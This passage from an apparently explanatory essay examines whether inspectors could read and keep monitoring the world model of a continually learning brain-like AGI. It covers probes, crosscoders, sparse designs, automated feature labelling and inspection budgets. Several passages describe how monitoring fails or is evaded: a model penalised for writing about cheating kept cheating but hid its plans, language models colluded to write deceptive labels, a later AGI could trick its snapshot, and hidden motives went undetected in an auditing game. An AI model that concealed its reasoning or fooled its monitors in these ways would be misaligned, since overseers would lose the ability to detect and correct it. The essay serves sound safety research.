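Suppose that the cluster had two parts, happiness *h* and freedom *f*, each with its own direction at right angles to the other. In the training videos they were always equally active, so the inspectors' probe is the direction halfway between them, and it returns

(h + f) / √2

The probe's flourishing score is 1.41 for a contented village, with *h* and *f* both at 1, and 2.12 for a drugged future in which people are three times as happy and not free at all. If the valence attached to the concept of flourishing had the same weights, the AGI would prefer the drugged future.

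There is no correct new direction for the inspectors to find here, because they would have to decide how much freedom matters compared with happiness, which is a question about ethics rather than the AGI. Some people would also say that the drugged future isn't flourishing at all, however happy people are in it, and no weighted sum with positive weights can express that view.

This kind of change is also hard to notice, because the old probe still works on every ordinary example, where happiness and freedom still go together. The inspectors would find the split only if they tested the probe on unusual cases or looked for new concepts near the old one. An AGI that had learned about such drugs from a pharmacology textbook would probably have made the distinction long before anyone thought to test for it.

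Concepts can also merge or become more accurate. A system might start with separate concepts for the morning star and the evening star, then learn that both are Venus. That would be an improvement, so developers could not simply forbid concepts from changing.

### When the system stops caring

Byrnes argues that continual learning is bad for safety but that a capable AGI needs it. To illustrate the danger, he imagines being sworn in as president and wanting never to become corrupt. Giving an honest accountant all his bank passwords and continuing to meet a friend with good judgement might help, but nothing he did on the first day could guarantee what he would want years later. Similarly, an AGI that was sincerely trying to be helpful today would keep reading books and having ideas, and nobody knows how to be sure it would still be trying to help in six months.

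Byrnes argues that an AGI needs continual learning because it has to build on its own discoveries. Suppose it has learned that people usually buy less of something when the price rises, and then reads that many studies find no job losses from minimum wages. It works out a subtler view of labour markets that fits both. In a brain-like system, the same process would do this learning during development and on the job. Today's language models need two different processes, because a conversation doesn't change their weights. Byrnes sees solving the problem once instead of twice as an advantage. He compares a person without continual learning to someone with complete amnesia for new events.

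One of Byrnes's readers doubted that people learn this continuously. Remembering for a minute that someone's name is Fred may use a temporary store, and the lasting changes may come later, mostly during sleep. Byrnes thinks the hippocampus changes its synapses after a single event, but says he is unsure of the biochemistry. If the reader is right, a brain-like design could make most of its lasting changes at scheduled times, and a reading might stay valid between them.

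Developers could also keep a snapshot of an AGI they trusted and let it veto decisions by its later self. Byrnes thinks this may be a good idea, but notes that the later AGI might trick the snapshot, or might have become wiser, in which case the snapshot would hold it back. The snapshot would also lack the concepts its successor had learned. To judge a plan based on new physics, it would have to study the physics, and then it would no longer be the system the developers had checked.

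Since valence would have a known variable, developers could at least monitor it. They would have to be careful about what they compared, however. Let *z* be the activity of the concepts and *w* the weights that turn it into a valence. If learning rotates both by *R*, then

(Rw)·(Rz) = w·z

Further learning may change every weight in the AGI without changing what it likes. Showing the old and new versions the same film of a happy village and comparing their valences would be more informative than comparing their weights. Even then, a lower valence in the new version could mean that it cares less about the villagers, or that it has noticed they are actors.

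Something similar has happened in language models, with answers rather than desires. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. On average, the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant made the answers worse.

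Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news articles to a model's training data. The model's answers then improved on newspaper and textbook passages but were reversed on chat messages, where it took the human ones for AI. Probes at the positions of the text itself hardly changed. An inspector who checked only that the probe still worked would have missed the change in the model's answers.

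### How probes survive further training

Developers often train existing language models further, so researchers can test whether old readings still work on the new version. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to a chat model and a reasoning model derived from each. The reasoning models had been trained on a stronger AI's written reasoning.

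The direction that separated unsafe prompts from safe ones had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes worked about as well as before. Tsatsos measured their AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, and found that it changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main set of prompts.

Under the cosine rule, rotation alone would have left the probes with 82–86% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts in the reasoning models, but they kept 88–98%. One likely reason is that the direction turned partly towards others along which the prompts barely differ, where little could interfere with the reading. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in accuracy, so developers can't tell from the angle alone whether a probe still works.

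Two details make the result less reassuring. AUC depends only on how prompts rank against each other, but a monitor raises the alarm at a fixed threshold, and all the scores could shift without changing the ranking. In another test, the probes also flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that merely sounded dangerous, so some of what they were still detecting was alarming language.

Other readings have mostly stayed valid too. Tsatsos describes a 2024 test by Kissane and colleagues, who trained a sparse autoencoder on the base version of Mistral-7B and used it on the chat version. It preserved 98.85% of the chat model's ability to predict text, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model itself. But with a small Gemma model, the autoencoder trained on the base version reconstructed the chat version's activity poorly. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model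 Stitching* (2025) moved probes between separate models of different sizes, using a learned translation between their activity. Most worked reasonably well, but those for programming code and for identifying languages failed until the researchers retrained them.

These models had one or a few rounds of extra training, and a brain-like AGI would never stop learning. Suppose that each round of learning rotated a concept by 30 degrees, each time in a new direction unrelated to the earlier ones. The cosines would then multiply, and after five rounds an unchanged probe would read

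(cos 30°)⁵ ≈ 0.49

or about half the signal. The real loss might be smaller, as it was in Tsatsos's experiment. Some training also hardly moves anything: he found that models trained only by reinforcement learning had activity almost identical to that of their base models. Nobody has yet followed a probe through years of continual learning in a capable system.

### Comparing two versions

Inspectors who had studied one version of the system would not need to start again if they could find out what had changed in the next. Researchers call this kind of comparison **model diffing**. A common tool for it is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns a single dictionary of features from the activity of two models. Some of these features appear in both models and others in only one. Because the crosscoder learns how each model represents each feature, it can recognise a concept even when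 its representation has changed between versions.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss features that only one model has, so *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model. The method found a feature in the Chinese model Qwen that controlled censorship and agreement with the Communist Party's narratives, and another in Meta's Llama for American exceptionalism. As with other sparse autoencoders, nobody had to specify these topics in advance.

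An AGI that learned a little every day would be a harder case than two separately trained models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) studies models before and after training on a narrow topic and reports that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to recover the few features that matter. It proposes a crosscoder designed for such small changes.

A crosscoder also describes what the system can represent, but in Laubrock's experiment the model's use of a representation changed much more than the representation itself. Developers would therefore have to compare the two versions' valences and behaviour as well as their features.

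They would also have to choose which versions to compare. If they always compared today's AGI with yesterday's, a change that took a year might be too small to show up in any one comparison. If they compared it with last year's, they would have to find that change among everything else the AGI had learned since.

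## Which design choices would make a brain-like system easier to inspect?

So far, inspectors have had to work with whatever system they were given, but the designers of a brain-like AGI could choose features that make its world model easier to read. Some of these features would make the system slower or less capable, so developers may need other reasons to adopt them. The evidence comes from small artificial networks, a few companies' products and argument.

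### Fewer connections

In most artificial networks, every neuron in a layer can influence every neuron in the next. If each neuron had only a few connections, an inspector could follow them by hand.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tested whether sparse weights make a model easier to inspect. At OpenAI, they trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the model as they could while it still did the task well. The remaining circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

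One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When the text ends, an attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

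The researchers used another circuit to predict mistakes. In Python, a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The model estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Suppose each open bracket adds 1 and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is above 0.15. A nested list that is ten tokens long has an average of 2/10 = 0.2, so the model correctly writes two. At 30 tokens the average is only 0.07, so the model writes only one. Gao and colleagues found that the real model does fail on long lists, and so do ordinary models of similar ability. Inspectors of an AGI could use this kind of understanding to predict failures that nobody had seen yet.

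However, the researchers chose three circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day to interpret. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ran an independent test without choosing tasks in advance. They deleted one nonzero weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places, such as "near words like 'shouted'". A rule passed if, on new text, it accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect and no more than 25% of the effect occurred where the rule did not apply. About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model and 9.6% in another sparse model had rules that reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

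Sparse wiring clearly helped, but most of the remaining weights still had no reliable description. The rules that describe the weights also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because today's chips work best on dense matrices. Gao and colleagues have found it hard to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match the best ones. The cortex has sparse wiring, so a brain-like AGI might have it anyway, and hardware suited to sparse wiring could reduce the extra compute.

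Developers could also train a small sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a learned translation between the two. In one experiment, researchers edited the sparse model's variable for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to use the other mark. They suggest trying this on a narrow subject such as deception. If the system never stopped learning, developers would have to keep retraining the sparse model.

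### Fewer active neurons

Designers can also limit how many neurons are active at once, which saves energy in brains and leaves fewer active neurons to inspect at any moment. But this doesn't guarantee that each neuron has only one meaning. For example, if cakes and tax returns each come up 1% of the time, a neuron that responds to both is still silent about 98% of the time.

The company Pathway designed its Dragon Hatchling language model to be both brain-inspired and interpretable. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, describe a model whose trained weights stay fixed during use, but which also has fast-changing "synapses" that serve as its working memory. If *Yᵢ* is the activity of neuron *i* in one layer and *Xⱼ* is that of neuron *j* in the next, the synapse between them strengthens by

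Δσᵢⱼ = Yᵢ Xⱼ

so it changes only when both neurons are active. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the other, this happens only 0.25% of the time. A synapse can therefore be much more selective than either of its neurons.

The researchers looked for synapses that tracked single concepts in a model trained on translations from the European Parliament. They found one that strengthened at the names of currencies and another for countries. The currency synapse responded to both "British Pound" and the French "livre sterling". They tested this synapse on 50 new sentences about currencies and 50 about other European politics. When each currency sentence was paired with each of the others, the currency sentence gave the higher reading in about 95% of pairs.

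This result is promising but narrow. A group of 8,192 neurons, the size used in one of Pathway's small models, has about 67 million possible synapses, so finding a few readable ones doesn't show that most are readable. Sentences about prices or budgets would have been a harder test than sentences about politics in general. The test also didn't include changing the synapse to see whether the translation changed.

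Outside tests of Pathway's Dragon Hatchling (BDH) have measured how well it learns, but not how easy it is to interpret. CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026) describes a small version that learned to write plausible Polish, and notes that Pathway's paper lacks a full comparison with sparse autoencoders or circuit analysis. SlayerLab's *BDH vs Linear-Attention Baselines* reports that BDH predicted text better than four rivals at three sizes. But the largest BDH model did slightly worse than the smallest, so these short training runs tell us little about how the design scales. Pathway claims only that BDH matches transformers built like GPT-2, a model from 2019, at up to a billion parameters.

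A readable design helps outsiders only if they can inspect the system. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that solves visual puzzles, but Pathway keeps the model's exact update rules secret. Outside auditors, who are also co-authors of the paper, confirmed the model's score without access to its weights.

### Giving neurons a location

Long connections in the brain take up space and energy, so neurons that work together tend to be close to each other. Programmers can imitate this by giving each artificial neuron a position and training the network to minimise

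task error + λ Σ |wᵢⱼ| dᵢⱼ

where *wᵢⱼ* is the strength of the connection between neurons *i* and *j*, and *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between them. A connection across ten units of space then costs ten times as much as an equally strong one across one unit.

Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark (2023) trained small networks with a penalty of this kind and let neurons swap places to shorten their connections. When a formula had independent parts, the network split into separate pieces visible in a drawing. Inspectors of a larger system could use such a drawing to decide where to look first.

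Topographic networks are trained so that neighbouring neurons respond to similar things. Eshed Margalit and colleagues (2024) trained a vision network this way, and it developed patches that respond to categories such as faces, much as the visual cortex does. Neil Rathi and colleagues (2024) trained a language model in a similar way and found clusters that responded more strongly to nouns or verbs.

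Other modules may not mean anything to people. Jascha Achterberg and colleagues (2023) trained networks with a wiring cost on a simple navigation task. Neurons with similar jobs ended up near each other, but individual neurons still responded to mixtures of facts, as neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex do. Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman (2025) joined small networks with varying numbers of connections. They found that each network reliably developed its own job only when very few connections joined them and the task had parts worth separating.

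Modules can also appear without a wiring penalty. Kosowski and colleagues found that the connections in their trained models were far more modular than those in random networks, but they didn't identify what the modules did.

Penalties on long connections usually reduce accuracy somewhat, because they rule out some useful connections. Developers might still accept them on chips where moving data over long distances uses a lot of energy.

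### Recording where a value came from

Byrnes suggests that a brain-like AGI could keep a record of how it came to value things, so that inspectors who find that it values computing power, for example, could look up how that happened. In his smartphone example, the record would link an innate drive to "checking Twitter", and "checking Twitter" to "reaching for the phone". The system itself would not use these links, which would be only for people to read. He presents this as brainstorming and doesn't know whether it would work.

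The record would be small if it left out minor influences. A world model with a million concepts has 10¹² ordered pairs of concepts, but if the system kept only the ten largest sources of each concept's valence, it would need ten million entries.

Every chain would start at a drive that programmers had written and named. The concepts in the middle would still have no labels, and some might have split or changed since the system recorded them. The reason the system first wanted something may also differ from the reason it wants it now, just as a person may take a job for the money and stay for the colleagues. Inspectors could use the record to choose which goal to test, but they would still need to run the test by making the supposed goal worthless, as Adams and Dickinson did with their rats.

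### One value channel for each drive

A simpler way to preserve part of this history is to keep a separate valence for each drive. Suppose that the total reward *s* is the sum of the rewards from several drives, *s₁ + s₂ + …*, and that each drive has its own Thought Assessor. The weight that assessor *k* gives to concept *i* changes by

Δwᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = η (sₖ − pₖ) zᵢ

where *pₖ* is that assessor's prediction. Adding up these changes over all the drives gives

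η (s − p) zᵢ

Giving each drive its own assessor makes the system easier to inspect because the log then records the drives separately. If the assessors are weighted sums and the programmers simply add up the drives' rewards, the assessors together change exactly as a single assessor would, so the system behaves the same either way. With 20 drives and a million concepts, this design would add 19 million weights, far fewer than a large world model has.

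The match would no longer be exact if the assessors were nonlinear networks, or if hunger multiplied the value of sweetness rather than adding to it. Even so, Harm van Seijen and colleagues (2017) used this design successfully in a *Ms. Pac-Man* player, which had separate value estimates for objects such as pellets, fruit and ghosts. The player reached the game's maximum score of 999,990, partly because each estimate was easier to learn than a single total. Developers might therefore choose this design for its performance. But van Seijen's team already knew what mattered in the game, and the drives of an AGI might be much harder to separate.

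### Merging new knowledge on a schedule

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain has two learning systems because fast learning tends to overwrite old knowledge. The hippocampus stores new events quickly, then replays them so that the cortex can learn from them gradually. A brain-like AGI could do the same thing on a timetable:

1. During the day, new learning goes only into a small, fast store. The main world model stays fixed, so yesterday's readings of it remain valid.
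2. At night, the system merges the day's learning into a copy of the world model.
3. Inspectors compare the copy with the original, using fixed inputs, valences and model diffing.
4. If they find nothing alarming, the copy replaces the original.

The Dragon Hatchling has part of this design, since its fast synapses change while its trained weights stay fixed. But it has no way to move what the synapses learn into the weights. In a discussion of *The Dragon Hatchling*, the developers call this a "really nice research area". The fast store may also be small. Kosowski and colleagues estimate that a layer with *n* neurons can hold between √*n* and *n* facts without confusing them, ignoring slowly growing factors. For 32,768 neurons, that is between 181 and 32,768 facts, so a busy AGI might need to merge more than once a day.

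Inspectors couldn't rely only on reading the store, because harmless-looking memories can have unexpected effects once a system learns from them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. Another copy of the same original model, trained on those numbers, came to like owls too, though people reading the numbers would have found nothing about owls in them. An AGI that trained on its own memories would also be learning from a system very similar to itself.

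Merging can also cause problems that neither part had. Kosowski and colleagues merged two models they had trained, one on French and one on Portuguese. The merged model still translated both languages into English fairly well, but it mixed them when translating from English. A little more training fixed this. Inspectors would therefore have to test the merged copy as well as read the store, and nobody has tried this with a system that learns continually.

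Developers have good reasons to merge on a schedule, because it protects old knowledge and lets them test each version before using it. They would have less reason to wait for a slow inspection while their competitors continued development.

### Concepts that people name in advance

Designers could make a network pass its information through a layer of variables that people have named in advance. An inspector could then read that layer directly, much as they could read the named statements in Bengio's Scientist AI.

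Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable AI, has built a language model called Steerling-8B with a layer that lets users see which concepts contributed to each piece of text, and strengthen or suppress them. The company says the model performs about as well as others trained on 1.5 to 7 times as much data, so the layer may not reduce ability much at this size.

However, the names don't always give people precise control. When Steerling described a computer scientist as a man, the company made the description gender-neutral by suppressing a concept called "Person-Role Nouns". That name covers teachers and plumbers as well as gender, so suppressing the concept might have side effects.

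A named variable can also carry information that its name doesn't describe. Suppose the layer stores "contains cake" as a 16-bit number, although yes or no needs only one bit. The other 15 bits could represent how certain the network is, or something unrelated to cake. With 1,000 such variables, the network would have 15,000 spare bits. Designers could remove the hidden information by rounding every value to yes or no, but then the variables could no longer represent how certain the network is.

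A brain-like AGI poses a harder problem because it would keep forming new concepts. With a fixed list of names, it would have to describe every discovery in old terms. If the list could grow, inspectors would again have to interpret unlabelled concepts in order to name the new entries.

Developers could instead require the system to write its reasoning in words, but this is expensive. Engdahl and colleagues point out that such a system has to convert every intermediate step into text and read it back. BDH-CQ skips this and solves 29.5% of the puzzles in the public ARC-AGI-1 test for about $0.0007 each. After a price cut, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on a low-effort setting cost about 11 times as much and solved 34.2%. The comparison isn't entirely fair because BDH-CQ is a specialized model, but savings of this size would tempt developers to give up readable reasoning.

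### Using the tools during training

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes to control what a system learns, whereas all the choices above change what it is made of. A training example normally changes a network in many ways at once. For example, a text in which a pirate solves maths problems teaches a model both maths and pirate talk. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to divide the change into named parts, so that developers, or another AI following written principles, could keep the maths and discard the pirate talk.

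The obvious way to discard it is to remove the pirate direction *d* (of length 1) from the update *g*:

g′ = g − (g·d) d

Goodfire says this eventually fails because the examples still reward pirate talk, so the model learns another way to represent it. The company says better methods work with the training process rather than against it.

Goodfire trained a probe to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and used the probe's readings as a reward when training the model. The probe read a frozen copy of the model, so training could change the text given to the copy but could not directly change the copy's internal activity to evade detection. Hallucinations fell, and the probe still worked on the trained model after billions of tokens of training.

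Many safety researchers oppose training of this kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts also favours bad thoughts that the detector misses. Zvi Mowshowitz calls it "the most forbidden technique", because developers may lose the tool they need to notice problems. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped writing about its plans.

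Goodfire replies that developers could train with some tools and test with others. This would help if the tools had different weaknesses, but a probe and a sparse autoencoder read the same activity, so training that hid something from one might hide it from both. Hallucinations are also easier to check than motives, because people can compare a statement with an encyclopedia. I think Goodfire's experiment shows that training with a probe doesn't necessarily ruin the probe, but it doesn't show that training with one to reduce deception would be safe.

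A brain-like AGI would never stop training, so the frozen copy would gradually become outdated. Goodfire says that perhaps the most challenging problem for its approach is that what a model's parts mean changes during training.

### Ranking the choices

The table lists the design choices in order of how strong the evidence is that they make a system easier to inspect, strongest first. The last column ranks them by how likely developers are to adopt them for other reasons, with 1 the most likely. Both rankings are my judgement.

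| Design choice | Evidence that it helps inspection | Adoption for other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse wiring | Good in small models, with an independent test | 8: far too expensive on today's chips |
| Separate value channels | Exact in a simple model, useful in a game | 3: can make learning easier |
| Named concept layers | A working language model, but mostly the company's own claims | 7: useful where customers demand explanations |
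| Sparse activity | A few readable synapses, with no independent test of them | 1: saves energy on suitable hardware |
| Training guided by interpretability | The company's own results, with serious objections | 4: gives developers more control over what a model learns |
| Wiring costs and topographic maps | Readable modules in some small networks, mixtures in others | 5: could reduce the energy spent moving data |
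| Scheduled merging | Argument only | 2: protects old knowledge and allows testing |
| Records of origin | Argument only | 6: could help with debugging |

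## Could inspection keep up with the size and speed of the system?

Even if inspectors could understand any single concept in a brain-like AGI, there might be too many to read, and the system might change them faster than people could reread them. These are two of Byrnes's four obstacles. Simple arithmetic gives some idea of how serious they are, but it relies on guesses because nobody has such a system to measure. The evidence on faster inspection methods comes from language models.

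### A budget for inspectors

Suppose that the world model contains a million concepts and that an inspector needs ten minutes to understand each one. The first reading takes ten million minutes, or about 83 years of work for one person who works 2,000 hours a year. If learning then changes 1% of the concepts every day, inspectors have to reread 10,000 concepts a day. For *N* concepts, of which a share *c* changes each day, and *t* minutes per concept, the number of inspectors who have to work eight hours a day is

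n = N c t / (60 × 8)

which comes to 208. If they took weekends and holidays off while the system kept learning, the company would need about 300.

| Assumption changed | First reading (person-years) | Inspectors needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 208 |
| One minute per concept | 8 | 21 |
| One working day per concept | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 million concepts | 2,500 | 6,250 |
| 0.1% change each day | 83 | 21 |
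| Learning ten times as fast | 83 | 2,083 |

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed three experts as they judged features from a sparse autoencoder. Each judgement took about half a minute to a minute, but the experts were mostly checking labels that language models had already written. The circuits that OpenAI's researchers found in their sparse models each took about a day to interpret. The figure of 30 million comes from the replacement model that Anthropic used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

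The daily rate of change is the least certain number. Much of the change might be drift that inspectors could correct by realigning their probes, leaving them to reread only the concepts whose meaning had changed. But Byrnes expects brain-like AGIs to run at 10 to 100 times human speed, and expects millions of them to be in use soon after the first. Identical copies could share a first reading, but each copy that went on learning separately would need its own inspectors. A large company could afford 200 inspectors, but not 200 for each of a million copies.

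### Letting AI write the labels

AI systems could do most of this inspection. Researchers began to automate it in 2023, when OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* described using GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of the much older GPT-2. Most of the labels scored poorly, and just over 1,000, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8 out of 1. People wrote better labels.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a cheaper version for the features of sparse autoencoders:

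1. They run ten million tokens of text through a model and record where each feature is active.
2. A language model sees 40 short excerpts in which the feature is active, with the relevant words marked, and writes a description.
3. Another language model reads the description and tries to predict where the feature is active in other excerpts.

There are several ways to score the third step. In simulation, which OpenAI used, the scorer predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. In detection, the scorer only has to identify which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given excerpts with some words marked and predicts whether the right words are marked.

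Paulo and colleagues estimated that writing a million labels would cost $200 at 2024 prices. Scoring them by both detection and fuzzing with an open model would add about $12,600. At those rates, relabelling and scoring 10,000 changed concepts a day would cost about $130. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a higher price with GPT-4.1, about $50 for 540 features, including $45 for scoring. Even at that rate, the daily cost would be only about $930, so price is not the main problem with automated labelling.

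### How good are the labels?

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 of the labels fitted the text. The fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, compared with about 0.6 for simulation and detection. The labels also did about as well on the automatic scores as labels written by people, a clear improvement on 2023.

Kim and colleagues used experts and a classifier to assess labels for 16,384 features of a model called Gemma-2-9b, and concluded that only 45–51% of the features were well explained. Most of the others seemed to have no coherent pattern to explain, so better labels would not have helped. These percentages are rough because each expert personally judged only about 100 features, and the classifier extended their judgements to the rest with poor accuracy.

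The more reliable result comes from 233 features that at least one expert had judged by hand. One of the researchers labelled these again, with help from an AI model, as a standard for comparison. A rule that used only automatic scores classed 58% of the incoherent features as well explained and identified 10% as incoherent, while the experts identified 67–87%. A company that checked labels by score alone would have believed it understood many features that had no clear meaning.

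The scores themselves can also mislead. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied a public collection of fuzzing tests in which most excerpts were cropped so that the feature's strongest word was in the middle. A simple rule could therefore answer "yes" whenever the middle word was marked, without reading the description at all. Chen compared the two by balanced accuracy:

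½ (share of correct markings accepted + share of wrong markings rejected)

The rule scored 0.979, and the language models that had read the descriptions scored 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct which words were marked, so the rule's score is approximate.

This doesn't show that the language models relied on the middle word. In the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer, their predictions rarely matched it. Chen also built simulation tests without this clue. On these, one scorer's predictions correlated with the true activity at 0.331 when it had the right descriptions, but at only 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. The descriptions therefore contained real information, but a high score is good evidence only if it beats what a scorer could get without reading them.

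### Who checks the AI inspectors?

Suppose that an AI labeller wrongly flagged 1% of harmless concepts as dangerous, and that people checked only what it flagged. If 10,000 concepts changed each day, they would have about 100 false alarms to check, which would take about 17 hours. Two inspectors could then do work that would otherwise need 200. But the inspectors would never see the dangerous concepts that the labeller missed. In the best available test of this, Anthropic's auditing game, the automated auditor failed to find the hidden motive at least 85% of the time.

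The labeller has usually been more capable than the model it labelled. GPT-4 labelled GPT-2, and Paulo and colleagues used a model with 70 billion parameters to label models with 8 and 9 billion. With an AGI, the labeller might be the weaker system. Byrnes doubts that an AGI could judge the thoughts of an equally capable one in real time, probably even if the judging AGI ran 1,000 times as fast. Natural language autoencoders avoid the need for a weaker labeller by using modified copies of the model under study, but inspectors would then rely on a modified copy of a system they didn't trust.

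The labeller could also be dishonest. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Simon Lermen and others in which language models coordinated to write deceptive labels. Developers could make such coordination harder by using labellers from unrelated sources and having people check a random sample of the labels.

### What an accurate label can leave out

A label usually describes when a feature is active, which may not reveal what it does. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made a model write words related to reputation, though no simple description covered the text that activated it. Huang, Geiger and colleagues had tested OpenAI's labels for this problem in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) and found that even labels with high scores could fail to predict the effect of changing the neuron.

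Paulo and colleagues therefore proposed to score a label by its effect:

S = average log p(label | text written with the feature changed) − average log p(label | ordinary text)

Here *p* is the probability a language model assigns to the label after reading the text. A high score means that changing the feature makes the label easier to guess. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so the two methods are partly complementary.

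Rare uses are easy to miss as well. If 1% of a feature's activity has an unusual meaning, 40 randomly chosen excerpts have a chance of only

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

of including an example. Some features may provide no examples at all. In one dictionary with 131,000 features, about 15% were never active in the ten million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used. Their excerpts were also only 32 tokens long, and they expect such excerpts to explain features with longer contexts badly. A feature that tracked whether the system had kept up a lie over several conversations would be one of these.

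Another risk is that a feature has exceptions. One of Kim's experts found a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Neither feature looked wrong until the expert compared them. If a feature for deception had a similar gap, an inspector could describe it correctly and still miss some lies. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) raises the related possibility that automatic labels fail to identify features for abnormal behaviour.

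A dangerous plan can consist entirely of harmless concepts. Inspectors with accurate labels for "water supply", "valve" and "tonight" still couldn't tell from those labels what the system plans to do with the valve. A million concepts form about 500 billion pairs, so nobody could check every combination in advance. Inspectors would have to look at which concepts the system was combining as it ran.

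### Reading only what matters

Perhaps inspectors need to read only the concepts that affect the system's values and current plans. One inspector would need about five months to read the 5,000 concepts with the strongest valences for the first time. If 1% of those concepts changed each day, one inspector could almost keep up with the changes.

Reading current plans is harder. If the system had ten thoughts a second, it would have 864,000 a day, and checking them at one minute each would take 1,800 inspectors working eight-hour days. Software would have to select which thoughts people saw, for example those about to lead to an important action.

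Selecting by valence would miss beliefs that the system had no feelings about. An AGI that wanted to cure patients could kill them because of a false belief about a dose, and the number in that belief might have no valence. Developers could instead delete one concept at a time from a saved copy and see which deletions changed its behaviour. Computers could run these tests without much human work, but the tests would find only the concepts that mattered in the situations tested. A concept about escaping might have no effect until the system had a chance to escape.

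Inspectors could also focus on the concepts that a system can put into words. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, language models use these concepts for multi-step reasoning. But nobody knows whether a brain-like AGI would do the same, or whether habits learned over years would show up among these concepts.

Inspectors should also read some of the concepts that their selection rule left out, whatever the rule. One of Kim's experts asked for a similar check on the classifier's automatic labels. If 1,000 concepts chosen at random from those left out were all unimportant, the inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the unselected concepts mattered, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. In a world model with a million concepts, that could still leave almost 3,000 important ones unread.

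### The cost of pausing

A company with too few inspectors would have to pause its AGI's learning while they caught up. If it needs *n* inspectors and has only *m*, it can avoid a growing backlog by letting the system learn for a fraction *m/n* of the time. With 100 inspectors instead of the 208 needed, the system could learn about 48% of the time.

If people had to read every changed concept, faster chips would not let the system learn more per day, because the number of inspectors would limit its learning. A system that learned ten times as fast would need 2,083 inspectors. With 100, it could learn only 4.8% of the time and would learn as much per day as before. A rival that skipped inspection would learn about 21 times as much, so a developer would be under great pressure to drop the requirement.

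The company could keep running the system with a fixed world model in the meantime, but it would lose the benefit of the system's recent discoveries. It could also use one inspection for many copies. If 1,000 copies did not learn separately, a first reading of 83 person-years would come to about one person-month per copy.

Monitoring during operation would interrupt the system less. A probe takes so little computation that it could run on every thought, and developers could then use a slower tool to study whatever it flagged. For example, if a natural language autoencoder writes 300 tokens for each token it reads, applying it to one token in 10,000 would add only 3% to the text generated. Developers could also delay only actions that are hard to undo, such as transferring money, and let the rest continue.

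Developers already do some selective reading. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, for example, concentrates on misaligned thinking that models don't write down. To test whether Claude recognised an evaluation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 random tokens from each transcript. A sample that size is good for detecting a persistent suspicion but would often miss a brief one. A thought present at 1% of the tokens would appear in the sample only about 39% of the time.

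Shared rules could make pausing less of a competitive disadvantage, because a company's rivals would have to pause too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for developers to coordinate on the pace of frontier AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes publishing, among other things, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents. The company also plans to let outside evaluators work inside it, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Both plans are for today's AI and don't set rules for inspecting a world model.

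Rules would also have to specify what counts as inspection. If they required only a high labelling score, a company could comply by using flawed tests like the ones Chen examined. Outside evaluators could instead train hidden motives into copies of the system, as in the auditing game, and measure how many the company's inspectors found and how long they took.
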